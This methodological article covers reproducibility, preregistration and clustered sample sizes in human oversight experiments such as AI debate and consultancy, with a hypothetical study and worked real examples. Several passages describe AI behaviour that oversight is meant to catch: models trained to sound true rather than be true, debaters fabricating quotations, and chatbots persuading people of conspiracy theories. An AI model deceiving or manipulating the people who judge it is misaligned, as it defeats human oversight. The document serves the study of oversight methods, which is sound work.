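# Reproducibility, preregistration and data release in human oversight studies

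## Oversight experiments with people and what it means to repeat one

Human oversight studies are experiments in which people judge the work of AI systems on questions that the judges could not reliably answer alone. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often the judges reach them. The studies test whether people can supervise a system that is more capable than they are, and which procedures help.

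Developers often train language models, the systems inside chatbots, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works while the raters can recognise a good answer, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot, the training favours answers that merely sound true. The search for methods that still work when the model knows more than its raters is called scalable oversight.

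An oversight experiment needs judges who don't know the answers and someone else who does. Sandwiching meets this requirement by testing non-experts who supervise a model on questions that experts can score. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of a weaker and a stronger group of people. The weaker group tries to match the stronger one with the model's help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues worked out in 2022. Both Bowman's team and Kenton's simplified the design by replacing the stronger group with a fixed answer key.

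Debate is one way to give the non-experts that help. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. The judge is usually a person, though some teams use a weaker model to save time and money. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the procedure in 2018, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater who makes a false claim should lose to an opponent who can expose it.

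To know whether the second debater adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask questions. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training, where a rater faces one persuasive system and cannot tell when it is wrong. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate between two answers. Kenton and colleagues cautioned that debate can probably beat an adviser who is wrong half the time easily, and they also compared debate with a judge who answers alone.

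Most of the early debate experiments created the gap in knowledge by hiding a text. Michael and colleagues took reading-comprehension questions about long passages from QuALITY and let the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. They kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader without a time limit got right. Hiding the story worked, since judges put the odds between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates before any argument.

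### One judge, one session

A hypothetical study has 24 judges and 40 science-fiction stories, and its design mostly follows that of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Each judge answers one question about each story, 20 after a debate and 20 after a consultancy. A second question about the same story would be unfair because the judge would already know parts of the plot.

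Dana, one of the 24, reads a question about a story, which asks why the lighthouse keeper on the asteroid switches off the beacon. Answer A is that he wants to stop a rescue ship from flying into wreckage. Answer B is that he wants to hide the station from the company that owns it. Dana has never read the story and cannot open it, but two copies of the same language model have the full text. The software has assigned A to one and B to the other, and each has instructions to persuade her.

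The judge reads a finished transcript of three rounds. In each round both debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each. Debater B opens by quoting the keeper telling his assistant to let the company search in the dark. Debater A quotes a passage about wreckage drifting across the shipping lane. Both quotations are marked yellow because the software has found those exact words in the story. Khan and colleagues considered this check essential, since a debater could otherwise make up a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. In the second round, debater A replies that the keeper speaks B's line days earlier, before any ship approaches. Debater B insists that the grudge explains everything but finds no quotation from the night itself.

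Dana chooses A, which is correct, and moves the confidence slider to 80%. The slider runs from 5% to 95% and has no setting at exactly 50%. The software stores her verdict, her confidence, the eleven minutes she took and her judge number.

Dana's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer. Michael and colleagues used the same rule, with a small deduction for each extra round a judge asked for. At 80% Dana scores log₂(0.8), or −0.32. Had B been correct, she would have scored log₂(0.2), or −2.32. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who always said 50% would score −1. Under this rule, judges get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Dana believes A has an 80% chance, reporting 80% gives her an expected score of −0.72, while exaggerating to 95% lowers it to −0.92, because the penalty for being wrong is so much larger.

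The next day Dana judges a consultancy about a different story. A single adviser has up to 300 words in each of three rounds, so both procedures allow 900 words of argument. Dana again reads a finished transcript, in which a second model questions the adviser, as in part of Khan and colleagues' study. She does not learn any correct answers until the study ends.

When all 24 judges have finished, the team has 960 decisions. Judges were right in 384 of the 480 debates (80%) and in 336 of the 480 consultancies (70%). The team publishes this as a ten-percentage-point advantage for debate.

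### What a second team would have to match

A summary of the study would not have room for much of what produced those two percentages. To repeat the study, a second team would need at least the following.

| Condition | In the invented study | How a change could move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 questions, each with one right and one tempting wrong answer | A less tempting wrong answer makes both procedures look better |
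| Model | One dated version of one model writes every argument | Another version may be better at defending truths, falsehoods or both |
| Prompts | Fixed instructions, three rounds, word limits, access to the story | Longer arguments put more of the hidden story before the judge |
| Interface | Transcript, yellow marks on checked quotations, confidence slider | Without the marks, real and invented quotations look alike |
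| Judges | 24 adults who passed a practice round and get no feedback | Experienced debaters may notice a dodged question sooner |
| Pay | A flat hourly wage | Payment per verdict rewards speed |
| Exclusions | Nobody, once the practice round is over | Dropping some judges can raise one percentage and leave the other alone |
| Analysis | Share of correct verdicts under each procedure | Average scores also count confidence, and may rank the procedures differently |

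Two real studies on the same kind of stories differ in these ways. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, chosen by how far they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They gave the judges no feedback after the initial training. Michael and colleagues drew their judges from 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, and showed them the correct answer after every session so that they could learn from mistakes. Both approaches are reasonable, but a team that used debate without matching either study's judge selection and feedback would be running a different experiment.

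### Three ways to check the finding

Repeating a study can mean any of three separate checks, and researchers have used the words for them loosely. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the US nonprofit Center for Open Science admitted that its own well-known "reproducibility projects" had collected new data, which most people would call replication. It has since adopted the definitions in its staff's glossary, *A Brief Glossary of Terms about Repeatability* (2025), which uses "repeatability" as the umbrella term.

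Reproducibility means that the same data and the same analysis give the same result. A second team that downloads the 960 decisions and runs the original analysis should get 80% and 70%. If it gets 78% instead of 80%, somebody has made a copying error, lost a file or released a different version of the code. The second team doesn't need new judges, and agreement shows only that the arithmetic was reported correctly.

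Robustness means that the same data, analysed in another reasonable way, give the same result. Suppose three of the 24 judges sided with the consultant every time. The consultant was right in exactly half of the consultancies, so these three judges were too. One analyst might reasonably drop them as inattentive. Consultancy accuracy then rises from 70% to 73%, while debate accuracy stays at 80% because the three were as accurate as the other judges in debates. Debate's advantage shrinks from ten points to seven. Another analyst might just as reasonably keep them, because believing a confident adviser is the failure that consultancy is meant to measure.

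Replicability means that new data on the same question give the same result. The second team recruits 24 new judges, has the model write new transcripts, and finds 75% for debate and 71% for consultancy. This 4-point gap is in the same direction as the original but less than half the size, and with 480 verdicts on each side, chance alone could produce it. Whether that counts as a successful replication depends on the criterion, which the team should fix in a preregistration.

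Researchers who evaluate language technology usually use "reproduction" to mean rerunning a human evaluation with new evaluators, which in the terms above is a test of replicability.

### Direct replications and changed conditions

A direct replication keeps every condition that could plausibly matter and changes only what it must, such as the individual judges. It can never be exact. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, about presidents or about leaders. Someone repeating the lighthouse study with a newer model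 must likewise decide whether the original claim was about that model or about debate.

Other follow-ups change the conditions on purpose. Kenton and colleagues built on the prompts of Khan and colleagues wherever they could, but used only models as judges and expanded from one main reading task to nine tasks, including mathematics and questions with images. Such studies show how widely a finding applies, but they are much weaker as a check on the original, because a different result could mean either that the first finding was a fluke or that it was sound but does not extend to the new setting. A direct replication narrows the possibilities, though it may also fail by chance or because of a difference that nobody noticed.

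If the first team released its transcripts, a cheaper option in between is to have new judges read the old debates. This tests whether Dana and her colleagues were unusual judges, but not whether the model would write equally helpful debates a second time.

A successful replication has limits too, because both studies can share a flaw. Kenton and colleagues called the hidden-text design artificial, because future systems are likely to surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to a document. Repeating the lighthouse study faithfully, even ten times, would not answer that objection.

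### How often published findings hold up

The best available base rates come from social and behavioural science. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Separate teams ran each of the three checks on samples of those claims, and the results appeared in April 2026.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and could get the authors' data for only 144. They tested 143 papers, some with datasets rebuilt from public sources. About 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the reported figures, or within 0.05 for a p-value. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the rate of at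 least approximate reproduction was 91% where authors had shared both data and code, and 38% where analysts had to rebuild the dataset.

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts working independently. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. Of the 396 effect sizes that the team could compare, 34% were within 0.05 of a standard deviation of the original. Conclusions matched more often, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion on 34% of the claims. If anything, the sample favoured agreement with the original results, because the team left out studies whose data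 it could not obtain or whose published results it could not reproduce.

Tyner and colleagues collected new evidence, or found data that the original papers had not used, for 274 claims from 164 papers. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts once. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some of that drop was predictable, because the team had selected only positive findings, which include some that overestimated the effect by chance. The replication success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 criteria was used.

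The SCORE teams found that passing one check was only weakly related to passing the others, so a debate study whose code runs perfectly may still fail to replicate with new judges.

None of these papers was an oversight experiment with current language models, so the rates may not carry over exactly. Oversight studies have the advantage of being experiments. In the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues, nearly half of the experimental claims held up under every analyst's reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. Other differences count against oversight studies. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite the same rates as grounds for caution about single studies of people using AI. They note that such trials involve choices about model settings and prompts as well as the usual ones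 about analysis, and that the systems keep changing. Until someone repeats a new oversight study, a sensible starting estimate is even odds that a repeat would find an effect in the same direction, though smaller than the one reported.

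## Preregistering hypotheses and analyses

A preregistration is a time-stamped public plan of a study's hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analyses, which researchers file before they collect data. In the lighthouse study, the size of debate's lead depended on whether the analyst kept the three judges who always believed the consultant. Readers may worry that the team tried both analyses and published the one it liked, unless a preregistration had already specified whether to exclude such judges.

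Medicine adopted preregistration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Psychology and economics took it up later, as large projects failed to replicate many published findings. In a 2015 psychology project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

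Preregistration separates confirmatory analyses, which researchers specify in the plan, from exploratory ones, which they choose after seeing the data. Exploratory analysis is legitimate and often produces the most interesting ideas, but its p-values are harder to interpret because nobody outside the team knows how many other comparisons showed no effect.

### How false positives accumulate

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Suppose that debate makes no difference at all, and that a team runs eight independent tests of whether it does. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

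1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34, or 34%.

If the team publishes only the test that worked, readers will think the chance of getting such a result by accident was 5%, when it was closer to 34%. Real tests usually share the same judges and questions, so the figure is normally below 34%, though still well above 5%.

Registering eight tests tells readers to allow for eight, but doesn't by itself lower the risk of a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/8, or 0.00625, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.005 for any new causal claim about AI's effects, with looser ones for direct replications and very large registered samples. Eight independent tests at 0.005 have a combined risk of about 4%. A team can also name one test as primary and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

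### What the plan fixes

The lighthouse team could have filed the following plan.

| Part of the plan | What the team files |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis, with direction | Judges will be right more often after debates than after consultancies |
| Primary outcome | Share of correct verdicts |
| Comparison arm | Consultancy, with the adviser wrong half the time |
| Sample size | 24 judges with 40 questions each, making 960 decisions |
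| Stopping rule | Collection ends when the 24th judge finishes, and nobody looks at accuracy before then |
| Exclusions | Nobody, once the practice round is over |
| Statistical model | A regression of correctness on procedure that allows for differences between judges and between questions, with a named simpler model if the software cannot fit it |
| What counts as support | Debate ahead, with p below 0.05 in a two-sided test |

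Preregistering the direction of the predicted effect matters because a clever researcher can explain almost any result afterwards. If debate had done worse, the team could have written that two conflicting arguments confuse people, and the explanation would have sounded just as plausible. Preregistering the stopping rule matters because a team that checks its results after every few judges, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, is more likely to get a significant result by chance.

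A preregistration can easily omit the rule for deciding whether a result supports a hypothesis. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate's benefit for human judges "transfers" to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, with p = 1.0. A p-value of 1.0 is no evidence of an effect. Under a preregistered threshold of 0.05, the paper should still report the rise but could not count it as support for transfer.

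### Choices peculiar to oversight experiments

Some decisions rarely arise in other fields, and standard registration forms don't cover them. The most important is which baseline the procedure has to beat. In the 2022 experiment summarised in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman's team used both the model alone and the participants' unaided performance as baselines. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares judges' accuracy after the debate with their accuracy before it. Michael and colleagues used consultancy as the baseline, as did Khan and colleagues.

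A stricter baseline is open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it chooses. A capable model is usually right, so judges do well if they simply believe it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues wrote in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that they knew of no published test in which an oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. A team that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that its procedure beats.

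The team must also decide which questions it may drop. Suppose the lighthouse researchers notice, after the results are in, that two of their 40 questions have disputable answers. Judges were right in 6 of the 24 debates on those questions and 12 of the 24 consultancies. Dropping both questions raises debate's lead from 10 points to almost 12. The researchers may be correct about the questions, but they checked them because the debates had gone badly. Having an expert check every question before the first session avoids the problem.

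Researchers also need to preregister a rule for scoring confidence. A verdict of exactly 50% could count as wrong, half right or missing. Some scores have no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, so analysts often restrict stated probabilities to between 1% and 99%. The choice of score can change which group performs better. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who had read arguments for both answers were right slightly more often than those who had not (73% against 69%), but they did worse on the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth.

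### A registered experiment with eight hypotheses

Recchia and colleagues preregistered two oversight experiments and published a list of their departures from both plans, which makes them a good worked case.

For the first experiment, the team recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 in an open-ended chat, then revised their probabilities. The team had already asked the model every question and recorded its answer, which they called its guess. Each participant received three questions where the guess was right and one where it was wrong, but knew only that the model was right most of the time.

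The study had a two-by-two design. Half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before starting the chat. Separately, half learned they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI imitating their questioning strategy became much more accurate. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference to their answers.

| Registered hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
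| H1: after the chat, participants give the correct answer a higher probability | 52% before, 75% after | Yes |
| H2: participants are right more often after the chat | 56% before, 69% after | Yes |
| H3: participants with the model's help beat the model alone | 71% against 75% | No, significantly worse |
| H4: participants move towards the model's guess | 53% before, 81% after | Yes |
| H5: they move less when the guess is wrong | Log-odds rose 0.80 when wrong, 1.51 when right | Yes |
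| H6: reading both arguments increases the gain in H1 | p = 0.38 | No |
| H7: reading both arguments increases the gain in H2 | p = 0.43 | No |
| H8: reading both arguments widens the difference in H5 | p = 0.48 | No |

(Log-odds are the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. The percentages for H1, H2 and H4 are estimates from regressions, which is why 69% differs slightly from the raw 71%.)

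The results for H2 and H3 show how much the baseline matters. Participants improved a lot on their own unaided answers (H2), but they would have done better by accepting every guess the model made (H3). Reporting only H2 would have made the result look like a success.

H5 has the weakest evidence of the four supported hypotheses. Its p-values were 0.02 and 0.03 in the two versions of the regression, while the other three hypotheses all had p-values below 0.001. Only those three would remain significant after correcting for eight tests.

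### An exploratory benefit

H8 was the hypothesis most relevant to oversight. If reading both arguments helps people tell a model's good answers from its bad ones, they should become more selective about when to follow it. The registered test found no evidence of this. In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who had read both arguments were right more often on the questions where the model's guess was wrong (p < 0.001).

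The two results are compatible. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the guess overall (1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60). H8 concerned the difference between right and wrong guesses, and a similar reduction in both cases leaves that difference unchanged. But participants who resist a wrong guess are more likely to end up on the correct answer. Their smaller movement looks more like general caution than skill at spotting errors.

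There is some reason to take the exploratory result seriously. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with models as judges, and a p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after a correction for eight tests. But the correction needed depends on how many exploratory comparisons the team looked at, which readers can't know.

Another problem is that the definition of a wrong guess includes cases where the participant had no error to catch. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the guess was wrong, but in 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the correct answer during the chat and had not plainly contradicted itself later. A follow-up should register accuracy on the model's mistakes as its primary outcome, and define a mistake by what the model told that participant.

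### When the registered analysis does not work

The plan for this experiment contained a logical error. It treated a participant's group (arguments or no arguments) both as an effect to estimate and as a layer of random variation containing the participants, but one variable cannot sensibly be both. The team removed the second use and reported that this did not meaningfully change any result.

The registered regression models for H2 and H7 failed to converge, meaning the software could not find a stable solution. Those for H1 and H6 gave singular fits, usually a sign that a model has more parts than the data can support. The team sensibly added simplified models and reported both kinds, but the conclusions about H2 and H7 therefore rest entirely on analyses that were not preregistered. The simplified models also do not account for each person having answered four questions, which can make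 a result look more certain than it is.

The team also changed its recruitment criteria. It had planned to recruit people who had taken an earlier reasoning test and had no professional experience of medicine or law and no experience of Lojban. Too many people dropped out of that test, so the team opened the study to any UK Prolific user with a computer and a 97% approval rating, which the plan allowed if too few people signed up. The plan also set rules for excluding participants who rushed or failed the comprehension questions, and the team replaced them until it had 192 participants.

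### A second experiment with a narrower plan

Recchia and colleagues registered only three hypotheses for their second experiment, partly to reduce the risk of false positives. They also registered the conditions for switching to simpler models.

The participants were 106 UK freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, everyone saw an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right on 75% of the questions. The intervention group also received research guidelines from GPT-4, written as questions to look into. The team predicted that these guidelines would increase the number of correct answers, the final log-odds of the correct answer, and the gain in those log-odds from start to finish.

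None of the three primary tests found a significant difference. Accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without (p = 0.19), and the other p-values were 0.13 and 0.09. But the main secondary analysis, also in the plan, found that the intervention group improved slightly less than the control group (p = 0.010). It addressed nearly the same question as the third hypothesis, using a regression that allowed for differences between people and between questions. Without a plan, the team could have presented either "guidelines make no difference" or "guidelines do harm" as the main finding. Because the team had named the simpler tests as primary, the main finding is the null result, and the possible harm is a hypothesis for another study to test.

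The team had registered two waves of 70 and 36 people. Some dropped out of the first, so the waves ended up as 67 and 39. Between the waves, the researchers decided that their instructions and incentives had been inadequate. They offered the second wave $15 for every correct answer and no longer asked people who finished early to use the full 20 minutes.

In the first wave, people with guidelines did significantly worse on all three measures, with p-values between 0.018 and 0.029. In the second wave, none of the measures differed significantly. If the team had stopped after 67 people, it would have had three significant findings of harm. The bonus may have made everyone more careful, the second wave may have been too small to show the effect, or the first wave's results may have been a fluke. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the pay and the instructions changed together.

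The researchers also added a group that was not in the plan, ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as the people with AI help. If that held up, it would mean that access to a model that was right 75% of the time had not improved people's scores. But ten people are too few to show this. Their scores varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, and the researchers had not assigned them to the group at random. The paper labels the comparison exploratory.

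### What readers gained from the registrations

The shorter conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), treats the first experiment as preliminary and covers it in two paragraphs. It reports that the model alone was significantly more accurate than participants who saw no arguments (75% against 69%, p = 0.003), but not significantly more accurate than those who saw both (73%, p = 0.37). The direct test of whether the arguments helped (H7) found no significant effect, though a reader could easily conclude from these two comparisons that they did. The conference version doesn't claim a benefit, but only the extended version reports the eight hypotheses, the failed regressions, the changes between waves and the ten unassisted people.

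Readers can learn most of this from the extended version without opening the registrations. But the researchers wrote its list of deviations themselves, and others need the dated plans to check whether that list is complete. The plans also record what the team predicted. Without them, nobody outside the team could tell whether the benefit on the model's mistakes was a confirmed prediction, which deserves much more trust, or a pattern the researchers noticed afterwards.

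### AsPredicted, OSF and registered reports

AsPredicted, hosted by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, offers a short standard form. It takes little time to complete, and a reader can compare it with a paper in minutes, but it leaves little room for prompts or model settings. OSF Registries, run by the Center for Open Science, accepts longer plans with code and materials attached. Recchia and colleagues used it for both experiments. Both services record when a team filed its plan but do not assess the plan's quality.

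In a registered report, journal reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the results whatever they turn out to be. Kelly and colleagues count this as independent verification, because someone outside the team confirms that the plan is complete and came before the data. The agreement also keeps null results from going unpublished. The drawback is that review can delay data collection by months.

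Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a short form, AsPredicted, to preregister three of the four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The experiments, with 3,996 Americans, measured how far a chatbot could move people's belief in a conspiracy theory by arguing for or against it. The remaining experiment repeated a registered design and analysis, changing only the chatbot's instructions to require accurate arguments. They had filed no separate plan for it, so they scrupulously labelled all its results exploratory, including one of their main findings, that this instruction cut the chatbot's power to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds.

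For most oversight experiments, a detailed OSF plan seems the best compromise. Registered reports suit replications of disputed findings, where both sides can agree on the test before anyone knows the result.

### Registering experiments on AI agents

Most debate experiments with human judges are also experiments on AI, because models write the arguments. A team can try fifty debater prompts in an afternoon, before paying any judges, and may report only the last one. In 2026, Vaccaro proposed a template for registering such choices. The template is meant for studies in which AI agents replace human participants, but much of it also fits oversight experiments.

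Researchers who use the template record the exact model version, its settings and the full text of every prompt. They state how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. If a model scores the results, they also register that model and its prompt. They disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried, and confirm that data collection has not begun. If they check robustness across models or prompts, they must list every one in advance and report them all afterwards.

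To show how much a result can depend on a researcher's choices, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls later estimates towards it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the anchoring index, but the models' results ranged from below zero (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models with similar results and presented them as a robustness check.

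John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Released code lets anyone rerun the experiment, which others think is enough, but it reproduces only the version the team kept and doesn't show the versions it abandoned. Vaccaro seems right on both points. The anchoring test shows how much choice researchers can have among versions, though not how often they exploit it.

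### Objections and replies

A preregistered plan need not tie researchers to a bad analysis or discourage them from following up surprises, as some fear. When the registered models failed in their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues reported the failure and added other models. They also published an unplanned finding, labeled as such. The real drawbacks are the time that planning takes and some embarrassment when the plan turns out to be wrong. Staged plans can allow for foreseeable problems. For example, a team might register that it will switch to a harder set of questions if pilot judges score above 90%.

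A more practical difficulty is that models change quickly. Google upgraded the Gemini model that Costello and colleagues were using while they were still collecting data. A preregistered plan can specify how the team will handle such a change, for example by analysing conversations from before and after the upgrade separately. Better still, a team can generate all of its transcripts before judging begins, as the lighthouse team did. The delay involved in a registered report is harder to avoid, because a developer may withdraw the model while reviewers are still assessing the plan.

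The most serious objection to preregistration is that many registrations are so vague that they are hard to violate, or that researchers ignore them. Recchia and colleagues changed both instructions and incentives between waves, but by their own account only the change in incentives explicitly departed from the registration. A dishonest team can also run the experiment first and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro concedes this, and relies on disclosed pilot work and released raw outputs to make such deception riskier. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to keep a public version history of the plan, record deviations as they happen, and report how closely they followed it.

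Evidence on whether preregistration improves research is mixed. Vaccaro cites three studies as early signs that registered work reports smaller effects and more null results. One, by Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021), found positive results in 44% of registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Another, by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024), found no difference in the share of positive results between ordinary preregistered studies and unregistered ones, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. The contrast suggests that outside review and a promise to publish have more effect than preregistration alone.

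There appears to be no published count of preregistered oversight experiments. For now, a reader has to look for a registry link in each paper, check that the registration predates data collection, and compare the registered primary outcome with the result in the abstract.

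## Sample size when the same judges decide many cases

A preregistered plan can fix a sample size that is too small. This happens easily in oversight experiments because each judge usually decides many cases, and researchers may count every decision as independent. If 20 judges each decide 20 debates, the study has 400 decisions, but some judges read more carefully than others and tend to be right more often. A judge's first 19 decisions therefore partly predict the twentieth, which adds less information than a decision by a new judge.

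With real judges, 400 decisions made by 20 people are worth somewhere between 20 and 400 independent observations, depending on how much the judges differ in accuracy. They would be worth only 20 if each judge were either always right or always wrong, and the full 400 if all judges were equally good and differed only by luck.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two decisions by the same judge are. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between judges. At 70% accuracy, a right-or-wrong decision has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If ρ is 0.1, the judges' long-run accuracies have a variance of 0.021, which is a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of the judges would then have a long-run accuracy between 56% and 84%.

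Let σ² be the variance of one decision and m the number of decisions per judge. The variance of a judge's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent decisions would give mσ² alone. Different judges don't affect one another, so averaging over them leaves the bracket unchanged. The bracket is the design effect:

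design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of decisions divided by the design effect. With 20 decisions per judge and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 decisions give about as much information as 138 independent ones.

Researchers mostly use the formula for trials that assign whole classes or clinics to a treatment. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that ρ varies very widely in practice, but that most values fall between 0 and 0.20. If some judges decide more cases than others, it suggests using the average number of cases per judge for m when the numbers are similar, or the largest number to be cautious.

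Extra decisions from the same judges soon add little information. If the 20 judges decide 40 cases each, their 800 decisions are equivalent to 163 independent ones, compared with 276 if 40 judges decide 20 cases each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 20 judges can't provide the equivalent of more than 20/0.1, or 200, independent decisions, however many cases they decide. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise advises that the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

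### What 138 effective decisions can show

Suppose the judges were right in 70% of the 400 debates. If we treat the decisions as independent, the standard error is √(0.21/400), or 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65.5% to 74.5%. With 138 effective decisions, the standard error is 3.9 points and the interval runs from about 62% to 78%.

Now suppose another 20 judges decide 20 consultancies each, with a true accuracy of 70%. The table gives the approximate chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level.

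| True accuracy after debate | Chance if all decisions were independent | Chance with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% | 15% |
| 80% | 91% | 49% |
| 85% | Over 99% | 86% |

A team that treated every decision as independent would expect a 90% chance of detecting a ten-point lead, but the actual chance is about 50%. For this study to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead, the true lead would have to be about 14 points.

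Ignoring the clustering also produces more false positives. If debate made no difference, an analysis that treated all 800 decisions as independent would still show a "significant" difference about 25% of the time, instead of 5%.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured a similar error with real raters. They took 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all labelled for safety, and simulated a comparison between two AI systems, one of which they had deliberately made worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.045 when they kept track of each rater across conversations and 0.019 when they did not. In a second dataset, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, modelling the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These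 raters were giving opinions, so the numbers may differ for judges choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

### Shared questions

Decisions about the same question are also alike, because some questions are harder and some debates happen to be clearer. If all 20 judges decide the same 20 questions, each question has 20 decisions, and the design effect gains a second term. With r decisions per question, it becomes

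1 + (m − 1)ρ(judge) + (r − 1)ρ(question)

If both correlations are 0.1, this is 1 + 1.9 + 1.9 = 4.8. The 400 decisions then give about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the confidence interval for 70% accuracy widens to between 60% and 80%. A team can leave out the question term if it only wants to describe accuracy on these 20 questions, but most teams want to draw conclusions about debate in general.

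*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to false medical claims, allowed for clustering when planning how many items people should label. Its 480 items came from ten medical questions, 48 for each. At ρ = 0.1, they would give about as much information as 84 independent items. Tests without human judges have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites a 2024 analysis by Miller in which standard errors that allowed for clustering could be more than three times the usual ones, which corresponds to a design effect above nine.

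### Mixed models

A mixed model can handle judges and questions together. For a comparison of debate with consultancy, the simplest version is

log-odds of a correct decision = β₀ + β₁ × debate + judge + question

where "debate" is 1 after a debate and 0 after a consultancy. The judge term raises or lowers the odds for everything that one judge decides, and the question term does the same for everyone who decides one question. The software estimates how widely these terms vary, and takes that variation into account in the standard error of β₁, which measures debate's advantage. Judges need not all decide the same number of cases.

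This version assumes that debate's benefit is the same for every judge and every question. If the same judges work under both procedures, the analyst should normally let the benefit vary between judges, and if the same questions appear under both, between questions too. Otherwise the analysis may overstate how certain the result is for new judges or questions. The fuller model needs more data and may fail to converge, as the registered models of Recchia's team did.

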